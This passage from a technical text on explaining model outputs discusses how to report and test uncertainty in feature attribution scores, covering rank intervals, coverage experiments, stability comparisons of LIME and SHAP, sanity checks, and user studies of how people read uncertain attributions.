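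The outputs under different ablations can also be nearly tied. In one example with 98 sentences, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the probabilities under ablation fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two remained. If the order within the clusters is noise, a method that scores just those two sentences can reach an LDS of about 0.97. But for the model that needs seven particular tokens, only one random ablation in 128 keeps them all. If the other 127 outputs are in arbitrary order, giving the seven tokens equal scores and the rest zero yields an LDS of about 0.02.

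ContextCite matched or outperformed all the baselines on LDS with only 32 ablations per response. One baseline removed each source individually, which by definition finds the source whose removal matters most. ContextCite's advantage partly reflects the choice of measure, because it fits its scores to random ablations that keep each source with 50% probability, and the LDS tests how well scores predict the effects of random ablations. Measuring the effect of deleting one sentence from an otherwise complete prompt requires a different test.

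### What to report

The most useful addition to a single explanation's scores is a rank interval for each token, along with the confidence level and the number of tokens compared. The tests behind the intervals should use differences between token scores computed on the same perturbations. If only the top $K$ tokens matter, the report should make clear whether the test verified their order or only which tokens belong in the top $K$. If tokens tie at the boundary, listing more than $K$ is better than dropping one arbitrarily.

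Researchers should choose the indifference level before seeing the scores and express it in the units of the model's output. For the running example, they might report that "France" and "capital" rank 1–2 and "is" ranks 3, with 95% simultaneous confidence and an indifference level of 0.05 in probability. If a partial order comes from several networks, the report should also include the number of networks and the maximum loss allowed for them.

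An evaluation that uses rank correlation should state how it treats ties and how well the reference agrees with a second, independent version of itself. It should also report agreement separately for pairs whose reference scores differ reliably, along with the number of such pairs. In the prompt with five important tokens, at most 485 of the 4,950 pairs meet this condition, and a method that ranks those five above the rest and in the right order gets all of them right.

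## How is a reported uncertainty tested, and does it help readers?

A 95% label on an interval means that 95% of intervals made in the same way should contain the target quantity. Checking the label takes many repetitions and a target with a known value, because a single interval cannot show whether the label is right.

### Counting how often an interval is right

To test coverage, a researcher takes a case where the exact score is known, runs the method many times with different random seeds, and counts how many of the intervals contain that score.

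The network that needs all 100 tokens of a prompt is a good test case because each token's Shapley value is known to be exactly 0.01. Suppose a method averages over 120 random orders of the tokens and reports the usual 95% interval. A token contributes only when it comes last, so its interval depends on how many of the 120 orders end with it.

| Times the token came last | Share of repetitions | Interval | Contains 0.01? |
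|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 to 0 | No |
| 1 | 36% | −0.008 to 0.025 | Yes |
| 2 | 22% | −0.006 to 0.040 | Yes |
| 3 or more | 12% | Wider | Almost always |

The intervals labelled 95% have a coverage of only 70%. More sampling helps slowly, and with 500 orders coverage is still only 87%.

The intervals that miss are also the narrowest, so someone who judged intervals by their width would prefer the wrong ones. Very wide intervals are no better. An interval from −1 to 1 contains every score that is possible for a probability, and it is useless. Width is a merit only when coverage is right. The interval score, a standard measure in forecasting, takes account of both:

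$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\times\,\text{distance by which the interval misses the target}.$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the interval, and $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval, so each unit of distance adds 40 to the score. Lower scores are better. The interval from 0 to 0 misses by 0.01 and scores 0.40, while the interval from −0.008 to 0.025 scores 0.033.

The measured coverage is itself an estimate. If the true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage will usually be between 91% and 99% with 100 repetitions, and between 94% and 96% with 1,000. On a real language model, 1,000 repetitions of this example would take about 12 million forward passes. A test would need less computation if it divided a prompt into ten sentences and ran the model once on each of the 1,024 possible subsets. The stored outputs would give the exact Shapley values, and every later repetition could reuse them.

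When the exact score can't be computed in practice, a test can use the score from a much larger run instead, as Slack and colleagues did. A second run of the same size isn't accurate enough, because both runs contain errors and its score would fall inside a correct 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

Averaging coverage over all tokens can hide low coverage on the important ones. If 95 irrelevant tokens have a coverage of 98% and five important ones have a coverage of 40%, the average is 95%. Coverage for the highest-scoring tokens should therefore be reported separately.

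### No target, no coverage

Some reported ranges have no true score to contain. For $f=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, the gradient gives each feature a score of 1, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give each feature 1/2. Both scores are exact, so a range from 1/2 to 1 describes only the disagreement between the methods.

Coverage is also undefined for intervals around the biases that ABO learns, because its published loss has no minimum. Defining it requires choosing a target, such as the median score over random starts. For a 1,000-token prompt, 1,000 restarts would estimate that median well and take about 400,000 forward passes. One could then draw sets of 20 restarts and count how often their intervals contain the median. Good coverage would show that the intervals describe the restarts correctly, but not that the median measures a token's importance.

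When an interval estimates a property of the process that generated the data, that property has a true value, but it is known only in simulations. Marx and colleagues therefore measured coverage on data they had generated themselves.

### Running four methods a hundred times

Many studies measure how much scores vary between runs instead of coverage. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) compared LIME, KernelSHAP, BayesLIME and CXPlain this way in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*. They used a diabetes dataset with 768 patients and eight features, and a synthetic dataset with 200,000 cases and 100 features. They ran each method 100 times on each of 100 cases and explained the same small neural network throughout.

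The table gives the average standard deviation of a feature's score and the disagreement between rankings. A disagreement of 0 means every run ranked the features identically, and 1 means the rankings had nothing in common.

| Method | Diabetes: standard deviation | Diabetes: rank disagreement | Synthetic: standard deviation | Synthetic: rank disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.57 |
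| KernelSHAP | 0.011 | 0.06 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.99 |
| BayesLIME | 0.031 | 0.86 | 0.088 | 0.97 |
| CXPlain | 0.048 | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

No method has the most stable rankings on every dataset. KernelSHAP's rankings are the most stable on the diabetes data but the least stable on the synthetic data. Its standard deviation of 3 × 10⁴⁵ must be a numerical failure, perhaps because the regression had too few perturbations for 100 features. BayesLIME's scores are essentially LIME scores with intervals added, so the large gap between BayesLIME and LIME probably reflects different settings. Madaan and colleagues show a synthetic explanation in which only three of the 100 features have substantial scores, so much of the rank disagreement there may come from near-ties among features that hardly matter.

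Madaan and colleagues also tested whether larger scores are more certain. For each case, they calculated the correlation between the features' scores and their standard deviations. The correlation averaged 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the synthetic data, so a long bar in a chart of attributions doesn't indicate a reliable score. But the formula as printed uses the scores with their signs, which could hide a relation between a score's size and its uncertainty. For example, scores of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 with standard deviations of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 have a correlation of 0, although the two large scores are less certain.

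Madaan and colleagues call inputs "stable instances" if nearly every run gives the same ranking. By their thresholds, which were stricter for the diabetes data, about 69% of the diabetes cases and 28% of the synthetic cases were stable under LIME. To predict which cases are stable, they find the nearest points on the classifier's decision boundary and mark a case as stable if the second-nearest point is at least 5% farther away than the nearest. If two points are about equally close, one set of perturbations may reflect the slope of the boundary at one point and the next set the slope at the other. About nine in ten of the cases marked as stable were in fact stable.

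Repeated runs can show that a method is unreliable, but stable scores can still mislead, as the near-zero scores for "It is not untrue" did. The amount of variation also depends on the model. Across five classifiers trained on the diabetes data, LIME's rank disagreement correlated at 0.84 with a measure of the decision boundary's complexity.

### Does uncertainty rise when the network is ruined?

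Another kind of test deliberately damages the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training data. If an attribution method gives the same map for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, the method can't be explaining what the correctly trained network learned.

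Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, use two tests to check the spread of attribution scores across a collection of networks. In the weight test, they replace the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the input onwards, and expect the spread to grow with each layer. In the label test, they expect a larger spread after training on shuffled labels than after training on the real ones.

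The table shows their results for networks that predict California house prices. The networks come from the same four sources as in the two researchers' later study of the coefficient of variation.

| Source of the networks | Guided backpropagation: weights | Guided backpropagation: labels | LIME: weights | LIME: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
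| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ensembles | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Dropout fails two of these four tests in the paper's results, although the paper concludes that dropout and ensembles always pass. Ensembles pass all four, though with LIME the spread rose once and then stayed level instead of growing with each layer.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also report that dropout passed both tests on CIFAR-10 images, with guided backpropagation and with integrated gradients. They measured the structural similarity between the maps before and after the damage, where 1 means identical. After training on shuffled labels, the similarity of the standard deviation maps was 0.51 for guided backpropagation and 0.89 for integrated gradients. Low similarity shows that a map changed, but the uncertainty could have risen or fallen. In the example they print for integrated gradients, the standard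 deviation map becomes almost blank as more weights are randomised. If the images share a scale, the uncertainty fell, although the test requires it to rise.

It is also doubtful that the spread should always grow when the weights are randomised. Suppose the trained networks are straight lines whose slopes have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If randomising the weights gives slopes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the spread falls to a fifth but still correctly describes how much the slopes vary. There is even less reason to expect estimation error to grow, since a method can calculate exact Shapley values as easily for a randomised network as for a trained one.

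Passing the tests is also weak evidence, because they check only the direction of the change, not the size of the standard deviations. The tests are most useful for finding an uncertainty estimate that doesn't depend on the network at all.

### Adding features that carry no information

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne test whether uncertainty in a model's prediction can flag unreliable explanations with little compute. They measure how much the prediction varies across the trees of a random forest or across dropout runs of a neural network. If it varies a lot, their system either skips the explanation or uses a more thorough method. They use this variation as a proxy for the attribution's reliability, and it doesn't give an interval for any attribution score.

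One of their experiments adds columns of random numbers to the data, up to ten for every real feature, and retrains the models. They then calculate the share of the total absolute SHAP score that falls on the real features:

$$\text{signal mass} = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{real}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

This measure resembles the Hit Ratio but uses random columns instead of irrelevant text. The researchers compared 50 cases with low prediction uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 chosen at random. Signal mass was highest for the low-uncertainty cases and lowest for the high-uncertainty cases, where more of the score went to the random columns.

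Mikriukov and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations are better when the prediction is more certain. But a forest trained on many random columns will use some of them by accident, and a correct attribution then gives them a score. For the forests, they used a version of SHAP that calculates Shapley values exactly, so the scores on the random columns reflect what the forest learned, not sampling error. Signal mass can also change when the random columns matter no more than before. If the real features score 0.4 and the random ones 0.1, signal mass is 80%. It falls to 50% if the real features score only 0.1 and the random ones still score 0.1.

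This experiment would become a coverage test if the model couldn't read the added columns at all. Their exact Shapley values would then be 0, and 95% of the intervals should contain 0. In a language model, one could insert extra tokens and block all attention to them. The test would be trivial for methods that average over random orders, because such a token never changes the output. It would be informative for regression methods, where the surrogate's misfit on other tokens can affect the score of an unused one. These predictions follow from the definitions, and Mikriukov and colleagues don't run the test.

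They also removed the features with the highest SHAP scores and found that the log-odds of the output changed more for low-uncertainty cases, which they took as a sign of more faithful explanations. But the difference may reflect the model's confidence more than the quality of the attribution, because the log-odds can drop more when a prediction starts out confident. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.5 changes the log-odds by 4.6, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 changes them by only 0.4.

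The evidence is better for stability under noisy inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues counted an explanation as stable if its feature rankings for the noisy and clean inputs had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.7. For random forests explained with SHAP, discarding the more uncertain half of the cases raised the share of stable explanations from about 81% to 99.6% on a beans dataset, from about 88% to 100% on a rice dataset, and from about 65% to 73.5% on a wine dataset. The starting shares are derived from the published precision and recall. For a neural network explained with LIME, discarding the more uncertain half of the wines lowered the average tau slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

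Prediction uncertainty can help identify which explanations to distrust, but how well it works depends on the data and the method. A confident prediction also does not guarantee a stable explanation, since Hwang and colleagues found some SHAP rankings that varied between runs even for confident predictions.

### What readers did with uncertain scores

An interval with perfect coverage may still not help readers. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested this in *Show or Suppress?* with a fictional winery job. Participants saw a system's predicted quality score for a wine, from 0 to 100, based on five chemical measurements. They gave their own estimate and accepted the wine if they thought its quality was above 50.

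The uncertainty came from two of the five measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, which had a known random error. To carry this error over to the attributions, the researchers drew many hypothetical readings and calculated each feature's score for each one. For a linear surrogate with slope $w$, the score is $w\,x$, so an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the reading $x$ gives the score a standard deviation of $|w|\sigma$. If the slope is 2 and the alcohol reading has a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of 2. The intervals don't include estimation error or model uncertainty.

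The researchers first drew each score's distribution as a violin plot, a shape that is wide where values are likely. In a pilot study, many participants couldn't learn to read these plots well enough to pass a comprehension test. The main study instead used a table with bars and, for each score, a "±" number equal to half the width of a 90% interval.

It compared four kinds of explanation, along with a version that had none:

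- Baseline gave the scores alone.
- Show added the ± numbers.
- Suppress gave altered scores that rely less on the uncertain measurements.
- ShowSuppress gave the altered scores with their own, smaller ± numbers.

The altered scores come from adding the penalty $\lambda\sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2$ to LIME's regression. This penalty shrinks the slopes of features with large measurement errors and shifts their scores to other features.

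After exclusions, the analysis covered 131 people recruited online, who each judged 15 wines with each of two versions. With the ± numbers, participants took 18.3 seconds per wine, compared with 15.3 seconds with Baseline. They made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15, compared with 12.6 with Baseline, but this difference was not statistically significant. Trust, confidence and perceived helpfulness didn't differ significantly either. With Suppress, participants made about 1.3 more correct decisions than with Baseline and reported more trust and confidence, without taking significantly longer.

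These results don't show that intervals are useless. Participants were told that the system could be wrong, but every prediction in the study was on the correct side of 50. Intervals are most valuable when they stop someone from following a bad prediction, and the study couldn't test that benefit. Because no prediction was on the wrong side, anything that made people follow the system more closely would improve their decisions, which may explain part of the benefit of Suppress.

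Suppress also changes only the explanation. In one example, it cuts alcohol's score from 2.5 to 1.3, although the model still uses alcohol exactly as before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some users might wrongly conclude that a suppressed feature hardly affects the prediction. Greater trust in such scores is of doubtful benefit to an auditor who needs to know what the model relied on.

Interviews with 12 other participants help explain the mixed results for Show. Several said the ± numbers helped them see where the prediction's uncertainty came from. Some used only one end of the interval, subtracting the margin to be safe or adding it because the wine might be good enough. One woman thought a low vinegar reading ought to raise the quality score, but the system gave it −0.1 ± 1.0. She used the margin to justify a positive value and raised her own estimate by 1. Another participant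 expected the feature margins to add up to the prediction's margin. For independent errors, the squares of the margins add up instead, so margins of 3 and 4 combine to 5.

In an exploratory analysis of the Show version, participants who were more comfortable with uncertainty gave estimates closer to the system's, differing by about 2.1 points compared with about 3.6 for the others. The same ± number can therefore lead some readers to follow a system and others to move away from it.

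A study of attribution intervals would need questions whose answers depend on the intervals. Researchers could ask people which of two features the model relied on more, accept "can't tell" as an answer, and check whether people choose it when the two scores are not reliably different.

### Uncertainty about the answer is a separate question

Coloured words can also show how unsure a language model is of its own answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 192 participants each judged a language model's answers to eight medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimates, and the others saw them for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. In the word version, a darker red background meant the model had given the word a lower probability.

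The result colours the words of the answer by their probability. It looks like an attribution heatmap, which instead colours the words of the prompt by their influence. A model can be certain of the word "Paris" in the answer while the attribution score of "France" in the prompt is very uncertain, and the reverse is also possible.

Participants who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw none. Accuracy was about 65% in both groups. Participants who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step opened fewer of the links provided and searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display may have let these participants judge the answer without outside sources, but they made no more correct decisions than the other groups did.

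These findings don't apply directly to attribution scores, because participants judged whether an answer was true, not why the model gave it. But they show that reporting uncertainty in more detail can increase agreement without improving accuracy, so a study of attribution intervals should measure whether readers reach correct conclusions as well as whether they trust the display.
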